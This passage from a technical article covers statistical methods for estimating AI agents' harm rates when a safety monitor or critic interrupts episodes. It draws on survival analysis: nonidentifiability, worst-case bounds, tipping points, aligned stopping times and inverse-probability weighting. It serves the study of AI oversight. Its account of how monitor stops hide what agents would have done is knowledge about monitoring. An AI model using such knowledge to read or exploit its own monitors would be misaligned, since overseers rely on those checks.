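| HotPotQA: Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 53.3 | 54.7 | 51.3 | 49.7 |
| HotPotQA: GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 68.7 | 67.3 | 66.7 |
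| HotPotQA: MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.0 | 38.5 | 34.7 | 36.7 |
| GAIA: Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| GAIA: GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3 | 27.8 | 23.3 | 31.1 |
| GAIA: MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 12.2 | 14.4 |

On HotPotQA, MiniMax falls from second place to last under every version of the critic. On GAIA, it starts in first place and loses it to GLM every time. The GAIA figures come from 30 tasks, too few to detect changes smaller than about 12 points, but MiniMax lost at least 30 points.

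Most of the damage came from interrupting agents that had the right answer within their first step or two. They often abandoned it and started searching, which prompted more interruptions. Episodes that could have ended early therefore hit the step budget, and the share of MiniMax's HotPotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3 to 46.1 per cent. Random interruptions, made as often as the critic's, lowered Qwen's HotPotQA score to 49.0 per cent, compared with 51.0 per cent for the critic in the same test, so the timing mattered little.

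Vasudev and colleagues summarise the effect with three rates. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the agent fails without the critic, *r* the share of those failures that the critic turns into successes (recovery), and *d* the share of the successes that it turns into failures (disruption). Then

change in success rate = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

The critic helps if *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). Qwen failed 89 per cent of tasks on ALFWorld, a simulated household. In a 50-task trial there, *r* was about 12 per cent and *d* about 56 per cent. This put the threshold at about 82 per cent, so the formula predicted a gain. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best version of the critic raised Qwen's success rate by 2.8 percentage points.

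The formula is true by definition, so its usefulness depends on whether the rates carry over from one set of tasks to another. Pooled over HotPotQA and GAIA, GLM's rates were *r* = 0.25 and *d* = 0.15, giving a threshold of about 38 per cent. GLM failed 66 per cent of GAIA tasks without the critic, so these rates predict a gain of about 11 points there. Its score instead fell by 3 to 11 points. With 30 tasks, some of that gap may be chance, but it supports the paper's advice to measure the rates on the intended kind of task before using a critic.

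This study measures task success, so it doesn't show how interventions affect harm. It does show that an episode with interventions can run to its natural end without revealing what the agent would have done alone. A tester who wants the rate without oversight should treat such an episode as censored at the first intervention.

### Why the record cannot show whether stops are informative

A tester cannot determine whether the stops were informative from data that contain only the time *Z* at which each episode ended and the indicator Δ of whether the event or a stop ended it. Tsiatis (1975) proved this in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* for animals exposed to several causes of death, where each animal dies of one cause and nobody sees when the others would have killed it.

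The proof uses an imaginary process in which two independent biased coins are flipped at each step *t*, one to decide whether the event happens and the other to decide whether the monitor stops the episode. The first coin's probability is the share of running episodes in the record in which the event happens at that step. The second coin's probability is the share of the remaining episodes that the monitor stops. This process produces exactly the same distribution of *Z* and Δ as the real one. Since the construction works for any record, every record is compatible with uninformative stops, including one from a monitor that halts only the most dangerous episodes.

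Agent A's true harm rate would be 14.0 per cent if 90 of its 180 stopped episodes would have ended in harm, but 6.1 per cent if only 11 would have, the same proportion as among its completed episodes. The times and indicators are identical in both cases.

Tsiatis also showed how large the resulting error can be. In his example, the probability that an animal would outlive age *t* under one cause and age *c* under the other is

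P(*T* > *t*, *C* > *c*) = exp(−λ*t* − μ*c* − δ*tc*)

where δ makes the two times dependent. If the first cause were the only one, the probability of surviving past age *t* would be exp(−λ*t*). An analyst who assumes independence calculates exp(−λ*t* − δ*t*²/2) instead. With λ and δ both 0.1, 67 per cent of animals would really survive past age 4, but the analyst's answer is 30 per cent. Here the assumption overstates the risk, because animals that would last long against one cause tend to die early of the other. With a monitor that stops dangerous episodes it understates the risk.

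He also warned that a model's good fit to the observed deaths is no evidence of independence, because a model that assumes independence can always reproduce them. Researchers often assumed independence and then took such a fit as support for it.

The theorem applies to records that contain only times and indicators. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions, for two standard families of models, under which additional variables make the answer recoverable. Both families restrict how those variables can change the timing of events. Agent logs contain far more than times and indicators, and a tester who knows why the monitor stopped each episode can use that knowledge. In either case, the tester adds an assumption or a fact about the monitor that isn't in the times and indicators.

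### Worst-case bounds

Even without such knowledge, the record limits what the harm rate can be. Wang, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the robustness of heterogeneous treatment effects in survival analysis*, split a patient group's average survival time into a part from patients whose deaths the trial recorded and a part from those who dropped out. The latter part stays unknown however many patients the trial enrols. An agent's harm rate without stops splits in the same way:

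harm rate = share of episodes with recorded harm + (share stopped × *q*)

where *q* is the share of stopped episodes that would have ended in harm. Nobody has observed *q*, but it must lie between 0 and 1. For A, the harm rate is 5.0 + 18*q* per cent, so it lies between 5.0 and 23.0 per cent. For B, it is 7.85 + 4.5*q* per cent, so it lies between 7.85 and 12.35 per cent.

The lower bound is the harm rate with oversight in place, and the upper bound is the rate of "harm or stop". The width of each range is the share of episodes that the monitor stopped. More episodes would reduce the sampling error in both bounds but would not narrow the range.

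B's range lies entirely inside A's, so the bounds don't show which agent is safer. A could be up to 15.15 points worse than B or up to 7.35 points better. If the monitor stopped only 20 per cent of warned episodes, A's range would be 12.0 to 16.0 per cent and B's 9.6 to 10.6, so A would be worse however the stopped episodes would have ended. In this example, the ranges don't overlap if the monitor stops fewer than about 31 per cent of warned episodes.

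The same reasoning gives bounds on the whole curve of harm over time. At each step, the lower bound is the share of episodes with a recorded harm so far, and the upper bound adds the share already stopped. Bedford and Meilijson, in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, credit these bounds to Peterson and note that they are as tight as possible at each point in time but not for the curve as a whole. For example, a curve that stays flat between steps 20 and 30 can fit between the bounds, but it can't be right if the record shows harms between those steps.

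Outside knowledge can narrow the range. Wang and colleagues let the researcher limit how long patients could survive after dropping out, such as three months for some lung cancers. A tester could similarly limit *q*. If earlier experience with the monitor suggested that between 35 and 60 per cent of stopped episodes would end in harm, A's range would shrink to 11.3 to 15.8 per cent and B's to 9.4 to 10.6 per cent. A would then be worse than B at every value in those ranges.

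Another possibility is that only some of the stops are informative. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2024) derives bounds for cases where researchers don't know which missing outcomes are informative. This suits a laboratory that halts whole jobs, because one episode may have caused the halt while the others only shared the job. Suppose A's record were the same, but at least half of its 180 stops were accidents of this kind, equally likely to affect any episode that the monitor had not stopped for its conduct. The accidentally stopped episodes would then have the same 6.1 per cent harm rate as the completed ones, and A's range would be about 5.5 to 14.5 per cent.

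### The tipping point

Instead of asking for the whole range of possible answers, a tester can ask how bad the stopped episodes would have to be to change the ranking. Assume that stopped episodes of both agents would end in harm equally often. A is then worse than B if

5.0 + 18*q* > 7.85 + 4.5*q*

which means that *q* is greater than 2.85/13.5, or about 21 per cent. This equals the break-even weight *w* for a stop in the composite estimand, but here it is a claim about what agents would have done.

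The share of stopped episodes that would have ended in harm can differ between A and B. If A's share is above about 41 per cent, A is worse than B even if all of B's stopped episodes would have ended in harm. If A's share is below about 16 per cent, A is safer even if none of B's would have. Between these values, the comparison also depends on B's share.

Drug regulators use this kind of *tipping-point analysis* when patients leave a trial early. *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (Oodally, Wang and colleagues, 2025) discusses CodeBreaK200, a trial that compared the lung cancer drug sotorasib with the older docetaxel. Sotorasib appeared to cut the risk of cancer growth or death by about a third. But 13 per cent of the patients assigned to docetaxel never took it, and most of them left within five weeks. For sotorasib, the figure was 1.2 per cent.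 If the patients who left were healthier than those who stayed, the trial made docetaxel look less effective than it was.

The US Food and Drug Administration calculated that the positive result would disappear if the docetaxel patients who left early had a 55 per cent lower risk than the main analysis assumed. The drug's maker called such assumptions overly optimistic about docetaxel and presented a different analysis, in which the result remained positive. Oodally and colleagues reconstructed the data from published curves and also got 55 per cent. By another method, the positive result disappeared if five of about 21 patients who left early had stayed free of progression until the end of the study. The two numbers are on different scales, so neither is evidence of a more fragile result than the other.

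The plausibility of a tipping point has to be judged separately, and Oodally and colleagues give reasons on both sides. At 55 per cent, the patients who left would have had a lower risk than those on sotorasib, which seems unlikely given how few other treatments they had. But the docetaxel survival curve moved only modestly at the tipping point, which suggests the result may not be robust. They recommend choosing the range of assumptions in advance, so that the results don't influence the choice.

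For agents A and B, the tester can compare the 21 per cent with what happened when the monitor gave a warning but let the episode continue. The monitor randomly let 20 of A's warned episodes continue, and 10 of them ended in harm. With so few episodes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of A's warned episodes that would end in harm is wide, from about 27 to 73 per cent, but all of it lies above 21 per cent. If B's share is similar, A is the more dangerous agent without a monitor. If the monitor had stopped every warned episode, the tester would have needed to continue some of them in a sandbox to estimate these shares.

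## Comparing agents at aligned stopping times

Agents often run for different lengths of time, and an evaluator can correct for this by cutting their trajectories at the same point before scoring them. Some rules for choosing that point add a new bias, and no rule recovers what a stopped agent would have done next.

### What makes a rule a stopping time

A *stopping time* is a rule for ending observation that uses only the information available up to that moment. Let *H*ₜ be everything the evaluator knows by step *t*, including the prefix and any scores from the monitor. A rule that ends observation at step τ is a stopping time if, for every *t*,

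*H*ₜ is enough to tell whether τ ≤ *t*

"Stop at step 50" is a stopping time, and so is "stop when the agent first opens a password file". The earlier of two stopping times is also a stopping time, so an evaluator can combine a step cap with an alarm.

"Stop one step before the first violation" is not a stopping time, because at that step nobody knows that a violation comes next. This rule would give every agent a clean record. A reviewer who reads finished transcripts and marks where the problem began makes the same mistake more subtly, because the same step might have seemed harmless in a run that ended well.

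Choosing where to cut each run in hindsight can also favour agents that run longer. Suppose each step is equally likely to raise or lower an agent's progress score by one point, starting from zero. At any step fixed in advance, the average score is zero. If the evaluator instead cuts each run at its highest score, the average score is 0.5 for runs of one step and 1.0 for runs of three.

A monitor's halt is normally a stopping time, because the monitor reacts to what it has already seen. The halt can still be informative.

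### A common fixed horizon

The simplest way to align stopping times is to score all agents at the same step. *UltraHorizon* (2025), a benchmark of long exploration tasks, tests agents both with and without a fixed number of steps, because some models submitted their answers too early and others too late. Its step count covers only interactions with the environment, not taking notes or running Python, so agents with equal step counts may still do unequal amounts of work.

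Companies face a similar choice when they test changes to a website or app. *It's About Time* (Ankargren, Frånberg and Schultzberg, 2024) compares two ways of measuring users who join a test on different days. A cumulative metric uses all the data on each user, while a windowed metric covers the same length of time for everyone. In the paper's example, the effect of a change after time *t* is 1 − e^(−0.1*t*), which is 0.39 at time 5 and 0.86 at time 20. If half the users have been in the test for time 5 and half for time 20, the cumulative metric gives about 0.63. Another test of the same change would give a different number if its users had joined earlier or later. The windowed result depends only on the window and the effect curve.

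The window works here because Ankargren and colleagues assume that when users join is unrelated to who they are. Some users have short records only because they joined late, whereas an agent that a monitor halted has a short record because of what it did. The halted agent also has no score at any later horizon.

The choice of horizon also affects the comparison. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between computer-using agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 hit a 20-step cap in 0.5 per cent of rounds and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 89.2 per cent. Doubling the cap to 40 steps raised Claude's pass rate by 1.8 percentage points and Gemini's by 10.0, from 3.0 to 13.0 per cent. Gemini still hit the cap in 44.1 per cent of rounds. Success within 20 steps and within 40 steps are both sensible estimands, but the gap between the agents is 8.2 points smaller at 40.

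Giving agents equal total time doesn't ensure a fair comparison either, because the best way to divide that time into runs can differ between agents. *Infrathon* (2026), which tests agents on optimising AI infrastructure, compares one long run with the best of several short runs that use the same total GPU time. GPT-6 Astra did better with one long run on all six tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 did better with short runs on three of them.

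In the worked example, the halfway point is the last step that every episode reaches. Neither agent has done any harm by then, so both score zero. Cutting every episode there treats the agents equally but discards the harm the comparison is meant to measure. The warning signs remain in the data, but they don't show how often each agent goes on to do harm.

### Landmarks

A *landmark analysis* keeps only the episodes still running at a chosen step, the landmark, and compares what happens afterwards. If the landmark comes just after the halfway stops, the analysis keeps 820 of A's episodes and 955 of B's. Their harm rates are 6.1 and 8.2 per cent, the same as when the evaluator drops the stopped episodes. If the landmark comes just before the stops, all the episodes qualify, but the monitor then removes the same ones.

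*Methodological Challenges of Emulating a Target Trial*, a study of when to start a cholesterol drug after a heart attack, warns that landmark analyses are prone to selection bias and that the choice of landmark is arbitrary. Selection can be just as strong in agent benchmarks. *MedCTA* (2026), a benchmark of clinical agents, tracks how long each agent's actions match a reference solution. After two steps, 17.8 per cent of GPT-4o's runs still matched, compared with 9.4 per cent of Qwen3.5-9B's and 0.9 per cent of gpt-5.4-nano's. A landmark analysis at step 2 that kept only the matching runs would therefore compare very different shares of each model's runs. *MedCTA* also notes that the tasks with longer matching prefixes are the hardest, and warns against interpreting accuracy after such a prefix as causal.

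Landmarks are more useful for choosing what to do with episodes that have already reached a given step. *A step toward defining optimal liposomal amphotericin B treatment duration* compares stopping an antifungal drug with continuing it, among patients who were all still taking it after 14 days. An operator could similarly take A's episodes that are still running at step 50 and ask whether to end them there. If the operator instead asks whether A or B is safer, the episodes still running at the landmark form two groups that the monitor has selected differently.

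### Running the same monitor silently on both agents

Suppose agent A has run with a monitor and agent B without one. Their harm rates are 5.0 and 10.1 per cent, but part of the gap is due to the monitor. The evaluator can run the monitor over B's logs without letting it act, and cut each trajectory at the point where the monitor would have halted it. If the silent monitor also lets a random tenth of warned episodes continue, B's rate falls to 7.85 per cent, and both rates now measure harm with oversight in place.

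For this to work, the monitor must see only the prefix at each step. If it scores whole transcripts, its score for a step can depend on what happened later. The transcript must also be cut after the usual delay between alert and halt. In OpenAI's September incident, the work stopped more than two hours after the alert, so cutting at the alert would have removed behaviour that occurred before the real halt.

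To learn how A would have behaved without stops, the evaluator has to keep the monitor from intervening on either agent from the start and leave the trajectories untruncated. Running the monitor over B's logs doesn't provide this information.

### Cutting pairs at the earlier stop

An evaluator can also pair each episode of A with one of B, and score both at the last point before either one stops. Baklicharov and colleagues developed this method for clinical trials, where they call it *Pairwise Last Observation Time*, or PLOT. Take one randomly chosen treated patient and one untreated patient. Let *T*¹ and *T*⁰ be the last times at which researchers observe them before an intercurrent event, and let *Y*¹ and *Y*⁰ be their outcomes. The estimand at time *t* is

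Ψₜ = E[*Y*¹(*M*) − *Y*⁰(*M*)], where *M* = min(*T*¹, *T*⁰, *t*)

If one patient in a pair leaves at week 30 and the other at week 80, PLOT compares their outcomes at week 30. The conditional version, CPLOT, pairs patients who had the same characteristics at the start of the trial. Similar patients tend to leave at similar times, so CPLOT usually compares them later and discards less data.

A randomised trial identifies both estimands without a model of why patients leave. The methods also don't require positivity, so they work even if every patient who crosses some threshold leaves. One of the paper's simulations resembles oversight by a monitor with such a threshold. Patients switched to another treatment as soon as a marker exceeded 2. The original treatment raised the marker but had no effect on the outcome, so the correct answer was zero. CPLOT averaged −0.002, compared with −0.38 for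 inverse-probability weighting and −0.69 for a comparison of patients who reached the end.

However, both versions can show an effect where none exists. The treated and untreated patients in a pair have the same cutting time, but patients with late cutting times may differ between the two groups. Baklicharov and colleagues show that this difference causes no bias if unmeasured factors only raise or lower the outcome by a constant amount. It can cause bias if the same factor affects both how the outcome changes over time and when the patient leaves. When they simulated such a factor, CPLOT's estimates averaged 0.14 instead of zero, and those from weighting averaged 0.80. When the factor was measured at the start, CPLOT's average returned to about zero, but PLOT's was −0.66.

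They also applied CPLOT to DEVOTE, a trial of two insulins, using data on 6,527 patients. After 132 weeks, CPLOT gave an estimate of 0.043 fewer episodes of severe low blood sugar per patient on insulin degludec than on insulin glargine (95 per cent confidence interval 0.018 to 0.069 fewer). Comparing only the patients still alive gave a similar difference, 0.049. Deaths were rare and fairly evenly split between the groups, at 171 and 192, so the trial is a weak test of whether CPLOT removes bias. It is better evidence of CPLOT's precision, because an existing estimator for patients who would survive on either insulin also gave 0.049 fewer episodes, but with an interval from 4.60 fewer to 4.50 more.

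The jumpy and calm agents from the earlier example show the effect of matching episodes by task difficulty. The two agents are equally safe, but the monitor stops the jumpy one far more often, especially on hard tasks. Suppose that all stops come before any harm. If the evaluator pairs episodes at random and cuts both at the earlier stop, the jumpy agent does harm in 2.6 per cent of pairs and the calm agent in 5.0 per cent. If the evaluator instead pairs hard tasks with hard tasks and easy with easy, both agents do harm in 2.5 per cent. That is far below their true rate of 11 per cent, but the comparison now correctly shows that they are equally safe.

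Agents A and B are a harder case. With random pairing, A's recorded harms count only if the monitor doesn't stop B, and vice versa:

A: 5.0% × 0.955 = 4.8%

B: 7.85% × 0.82 = 6.4%

A still looks safer, although it is the more harmful agent without stops. These figures are the harm rates from completed episodes, 6.1 and 8.2 per cent, each multiplied by the 78.3 per cent chance that the monitor stops neither agent in a pair. Baklicharov and colleagues give a formula for undoing this dilution and recovering the effect without intercurrent events. Here the formula puts A's harm rate 2.1 points below B's, but without stops A's rate is 3.9 points above B's.

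The formula fails because whatever causes the warning sign also raises the risk of harm in the second half, which violates the formula's conditions. The evaluator can't fix this by matching on the sign, because it appears only after the episode starts. Cutting both agents' episodes at the same point corrects for unequal running time, but it corrects for informative stops only if the evaluator can match on what causes them.

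Evaluators sometimes match trajectories by length instead of cutting them short. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares a model before and after reinforcement learning, using pairs of trajectories on the same task whose output lengths differ by at most 10 per cent. The matching produced 193 pairs across 89 tasks on Terminal-Bench, and the paper concludes only that it partly rules out length as an explanation. It excludes cases where training made the agent's output much longer or shorter. Length also depends partly on how the agent behaved, so the pairs are selected using information available only after the runs end.

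### Immortal time bias

A similar problem arises when an operator uses hindsight to compare stopping policies for a single agent. Suppose the operator wants to know how much more harm the agent would do with a cap of 100 steps than with a cap of 50. Sorting old episodes by how long they ran would bias the comparison if harm ends an episode, because every episode that ran past step 50 must have got through the first 50 steps without harm.

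Epidemiologists call such a period *immortal time*. *Immortal time bias in pharmaco-epidemiology* (2008) defines it as a span of follow-up in which the outcome could not occur because of how the researchers defined exposure. Researchers first identified the bias in the 1970s, in studies of heart transplants. Patients had to survive until their operation to count as transplant patients, which made transplants look more effective than they were.

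*How to estimate the effect of treatment duration on survival outcomes* (Hernán, 2018) gives an example in which aspirin has no effect and twelve people are randomly assigned to take it for zero, one or two years. In each group of four, one person dies in the first year and two in the second, so the risk of death is 75 per cent. Only three people take aspirin in both years, and two of them die, a risk of 67 per cent. Aspirin appears to help because this analysis leaves out the person assigned to two years who died in the first, even though that person followed the assigned treatment until death.

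Voinot, Simon-Tillaux and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating treatment duration effects via clone-censor-weight*, express the bias as a formula. Let *D* be how long a patient was actually treated, and *T*⁽ᵈ⁾ the time at which the patient would die under a policy of treatment for *d* years. If nothing else cuts the records short, average survival up to a horizon *m* among patients treated for exactly *d* years is

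E[min(*T*, *m*) | *D* = *d*] = E[min(*T*⁽ᵈ⁾, *m*) | *T*⁽ᵈ⁾ > *d*]

The condition on the right excludes everyone who would die within the first *d* years. The policy's real average includes them.

The resulting errors can be large. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes research on chemotherapy for colon cancer. When researchers grouped patients by the length of treatment they had completed, shorter treatment appeared to multiply the hazard of death by 3.33. After they removed the immortal time, the hazard ratio was 0.96, the same as in a randomised trial, though the corrected estimate was imprecise (confidence interval 0.43 to 2.14).

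### Cloning, censoring and weighting

The colon cancer researchers used a method called *clone-censor-weight*. It has three steps:

1. Copy each record once for every policy that it is compatible with at the start.
2. Censor each copy when the record first departs from that copy's policy.
3. Give more weight to the remaining copies, so that they also represent similar copies that were censored.

Hernán applies this to the eight people who start aspirin, copying each into a one-year and a two-year group. In the two-year group, three copies depart from the policy after the first year. Four of the five remaining copies die, a risk of 80 per cent, which is too high. Two of the deaths came in the first year, before anyone could depart from the policy, so those copies keep a weight of 1. The other three remaining copies had a one-in-two chance of continuing aspirin, so they get a weight of 2. The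 weighted risk is 6/8, or 75 per cent, which is correct.

Suppose an operator runs an agent for 1,000 episodes, each capped at 100 steps. In 100 of them, the agent does harm within the first 50 steps, which ends the episode. At step 50, the operator ends a random half of the remaining 900 episodes to free up machines. Of the 450 that continue, 90 end in harm.

| Method | Harm with a 50-step cap | Harm with a 100-step cap |
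|---|---|---|
| Group episodes by whether they ran past step 50 | 18.2% | 20.0% |
| Clone and censor, without weights | 10.0% | 34.5% |
| Clone, censor and weight | 10.0% | 28.0% |

The extra 50 steps nearly triple the risk, although grouping episodes by length makes them appear to add hardly any. Estimating risk under the 50-step policy requires no weights, since every longer episode includes the agent's first 50 steps. This assumes that the agent would behave the same way under either cap, which may be false if its instructions mention the cap. The 100-step policy requires weights because the episodes that the operator ended have no second half.

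Here the operator chose at random, so each continuing episode gets a weight of 2. If operators tend to end suspicious episodes, the weights must depend on the recorded history, and some episodes with each kind of history must continue. In simulations, Voinot and colleagues compared stopping a treatment at three years with continuing it to five. Cloning without weights gave biased estimates. Weighting worked well when they correctly modelled both departures from the policy and ordinary losses to follow-up, although a few very large weights made some estimates unstable. Using one model for both kinds of censoring could reintroduce the bias. For agents, this is a reason to model operators' stops separately from lost logs.

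### Policies with forced stops

A policy of "run for *t* steps unless something forces a stop" is more realistic than one that requires exactly *t* steps. Hernán's point that people who die have not departed from their treatment applies here. If an agent finishes its task or crashes at step 30, its episode is compatible with both the 50-step and the 100-step policy, so both copies stay in the analysis.

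The operator has to decide in advance which stops count as forced. A halt by the monitor may be part of the policy, but if the policy is "run for 100 steps without a monitor", the halt departs from it and the analyst censors the copy at that point. Similar episodes that continued then have to represent the censored copy. For agent A, these are the warned episodes that the monitor let through.

The policy can also depend on the agent's behaviour. For example, an operator might compare halting at a warning score of 0.8 with halting at 0.9. A run whose score never exceeds 0.7 is compatible with both policies. A run that the monitor halted at 0.8 is complete under the 0.8 policy, but the analyst must censor its copy under the 0.9 policy.

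The order of events within a step also matters. *Partitioning Time in Target Trial Emulation* (Tankpinou Zoumenou, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) divides follow-up into intervals and shows that the standard method can be biased if treatment affects the outcome within the same interval. The standard weights come only from patients who survived the interval, and survival may already depend on the treatment. The paper corrects this by relabeling the variables so that treatment belongs to the interval before the outcome it affects.

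Whether a halt comes before or after a harm in an agent's log depends on how the monitor works. A reviewer who approves tool calls before they run can prevent harm in the same step, but a monitor that reads the results can prevent harm only in later steps. An analyst who groups the log into blocks of ten steps may be unable to tell which came first.

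## Survival curves and inverse-probability-of-censoring weights

Cutting two agents' episodes at the same point discards whatever the longer ones recorded afterwards. Survival analysis, the statistics of times to events, uses each episode for as long as it ran. Its standard tools work when the stops are unrelated to what would have happened next. Analysts can extend these tools to a monitor's stops by weighting, if some episodes of every kind are not stopped.

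### The Kaplan–Meier estimator

Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published their estimator of the survival function in 1958. It uses the product formula for *S*(*t*) and estimates the hazard at each step from the episodes still running:

*Ŝ*(*t*) = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × … × (1 − *d*ₜ/*n*ₜ)

Here *n*ₛ is the number of episodes running at the start of step *s*, and *d*ₛ is the number in which the event happens at that step. A stopped episode counts towards *n*ₛ only until its stop.

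Suppose a tester runs ten episodes with a cap of 50 steps, and an operator ends five of them at random to free up machines.

| Step | What happens | Running before it | Factor | Estimated share without harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One harm | 10 | 9/10 | 90.0% |
| 15 | Operator ends two | 9 | none | 90.0% |
| 20 | One harm | 7 | 6/7 | 77.1% |
| 30 | Operator ends three | 6 | none | 77.1% |
| 40 | One harm | 3 | 2/3 | 51.4% |
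| 50 | Two reach the cap | 2 | none | 51.4% |

The estimated risk of harm by step 50 is 48.6 per cent. Counting the five stopped episodes as harmless would give 30 per cent, and dropping them would give 60 per cent. Dropping them overstates the risk because, as *On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights* explains, censoring is more likely to precede a late event than an early one, so the complete records contain too many early events.

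Weighting the remaining episodes to represent the stopped ones gives the same answer. After the two stops at step 15, seven episodes represent nine, so each counts as 1.29. After the three stops at step 30, each of the three that remain counts as 2.57. The three harms then add up to 1 + 1.29 + 2.57 = 4.86 out of ten.

An episode that finishes its task harmlessly at step 25 isn't censored, so it should stay in *n* until step 50. Removing it earlier would inflate the estimated risk.

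### Restricted mean survival time

A survival curve can be summarised by its area up to a chosen horizon τ, the *restricted mean survival time* (RMST):

RMST(τ) = *S*(0) + *S*(1) + … + *S*(τ − 1)

The restricted mean survival time (RMST) is the average number of steps before the event, with every episode that lasts past τ counted as τ. For the ten episodes, it is about 39.6 steps out of 50. Two agents with the same risk of harm by step 50 can have very different RMSTs if one does its harm early and the other late. Comparing their RMSTs requires using the same τ for both agents, and some episodes of each must still be running near τ.

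### The discrete-time hazard model

To see what raises or lowers the hazard, analysts often turn the log into a table with one row per episode and step, and fit a logistic regression to whether the event happened in that row:

log[*h*(*t*) / (1 − *h*(*t*))] = αₜ + β*X*

The terms αₜ let the hazard vary from step to step, and *X* describes the episode, for example which agent ran it. The number e^β is an *odds ratio*. An odds ratio of 5 raises a hazard of 2 per cent per step to about 9 per cent.

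The hazard can fall over the course of an episode even if the agent doesn't become more reliable as it works. Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance of failing at each step on half of its tasks and a 1 per cent chance on the other half. The hazard over all tasks is 5.5 per cent at step 1 but 2.2 per cent at step 21, because by then most of the remaining episodes are on the easier tasks.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that an agent's hazard of failing is constant per minute of the time a human would need for the task. The agent's half-life is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and the length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time is about a third of that. Later analyses fitted curves with a falling hazard instead. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a mixture of tasks can produce such a curve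 even if the hazard within each task is constant or rising. Distinguishing these cases requires recording which step went wrong, not just whether the agent finished.

Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in short and long tasks, using chains of arithmetic in which every step can be checked. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when it had 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Pooling short and long tasks in one Kaplan–Meier curve would therefore average two different hazards over the same early steps.

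### Two survival studies of language models

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapts the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take the small reward, which ended the episode, or keep waiting. The study covered 84,540 episodes with eight models and varied the agent's persona, whether it could see what other agents did, and whether it had to question itself before acting.

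Agents took the early reward in 14,025 episodes, about one in six. The Kaplan–Meier curves separated models that rarely took it, models that took it mostly at the start, and models that had a second rise in early-reward choices late on. In the hazard model, a child persona had an odds ratio of 8.65 compared with an adult one, which would raise a hazard of 1 per cent to about 8 per cent. Compulsory self-questioning slightly raised the hazard, with an odds ratio of 1.10.

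Bogdanov and colleagues treat an episode that reaches step 20 without a claim as censored at that step. No episode is censored earlier, so the Kaplan–Meier curve is the share of agents still waiting at each step. The study shows what survival curves add to a final success rate, but it doesn't test how well they handle episodes stopped early. Its overall RMST of 16.47 can't be the area under the curve over all 20 steps, because the 82.45 per cent of agents that waited to the end would alone contribute 16.49.

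In *Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025), the event is the first time a model changes an initially correct answer. Nine models answered 700 questions and then received up to eight follow-up messages that misled them, appealed to experts or applied other kinds of pressure. The conversations totaled 36,951 turns. If the answer is still correct after the eighth message, the conversation is censored, because a ninth might have changed the answer.

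Li and colleagues dropped conversations in which the first answer was wrong. This is reasonable for measuring how easily pressure sways a correct model, but each model is then tested on a different set of questions. A stronger model's set includes more hard questions, on which it may be easier to sway.

The study compared several survival models. In the Cox model, each variable multiplies the hazard by a constant factor. In accelerated failure time (AFT) models, each variable stretches or shrinks the time to the event. The best AFT models ranked conversations slightly better than the best Cox model, with concordance indices of 0.874 and 0.868, where 0.5 is chance. They also had about half the average prediction error, but this advantage is less certain because one AFT model has an error of 0.000 at the eighth turn, when 52 of the 140 conversations in the monitoring test were still correct.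 An evaluation that counted censored conversations as failures at the last turn could produce this score, and it would penalise the Cox models for correctly predicting survivors.

Sudden changes of subject between messages were associated with a much higher hazard, about 4.7 times as high for GPT-4o in the Cox model. Greater total drift over the conversation appeared to protect models, which Li and colleagues interpret as adaptation. But the AFT models use totals for whole conversations. If those totals run only to the turn at which a conversation failed, longer conversations accumulate more drift simply because they have more turns, which is a form of immortal time bias. The paper also reports a median survival of only 4.2 turns for the quarter of conversations with the most drift, which suggests that more drift goes with shorter survival.

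One of the AFT models served as a monitor in a retrospective test. It would have raised an alert before the failure in 76 per cent of the 88 conversations that failed, and a false alert in 19 per cent of the 52 that didn't. If it had ended each conversation at the first alert, about 63 of the 140 conversations would have run to their end, including 21 that failed. The failure rate among complete conversations would then have been 33 per cent, compared with a true rate of 63 per cent.

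### Why Kaplan–Meier fails on agents A and B

In the worked example, all the stops come at the halfway point and all the harm comes later. The Kaplan–Meier estimates are therefore 6.1 per cent (50/820) for A and 8.2 per cent (78.5/955) for B. Dropping the stopped episodes gives the same misleading figures.

The method gives each of the 820 remaining episodes the same weight, 1/0.82 or 1.22, so that together they also represent the 180 stopped ones. But 6.1 per cent of the remaining episodes end in harm, whereas 50 per cent of the stopped episodes, which had all shown a warning sign, would have done so.

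Adjusting for the type of task at the start wouldn't fix this, because the warning sign appears during the episode. *Doubly robust estimator of risk in the presence of censoring* raises the same concern about a Japanese trial of a cholesterol drug in which about 10 per cent of patients were censored early. It warns that censoring may depend on the outcomes patients would have had, even among patients who were alike at the start.

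### Deriving the weights

*Inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting* (IPCW) compensates for each stopped episode by giving more weight to episodes with the same history that continued. The best-known application is Robins and Finkelstein's (2000) *Correcting for Noncompliance and Dependent Censoring in an AIDS Clinical Trial*. A large fraction of the trial's patients had stopped their treatment or switched to the other one. Robins and Finkelstein treated each of these patients as censored at the first stop or switch, and used measurements taken during the trial to reweight the rest. The weighted analysis gave evidence that one of the drugs, bactrim, improved survival. Hsu and Taylor (2009) describe the method as deriving the weights from a separate model of censoring for each treatment.

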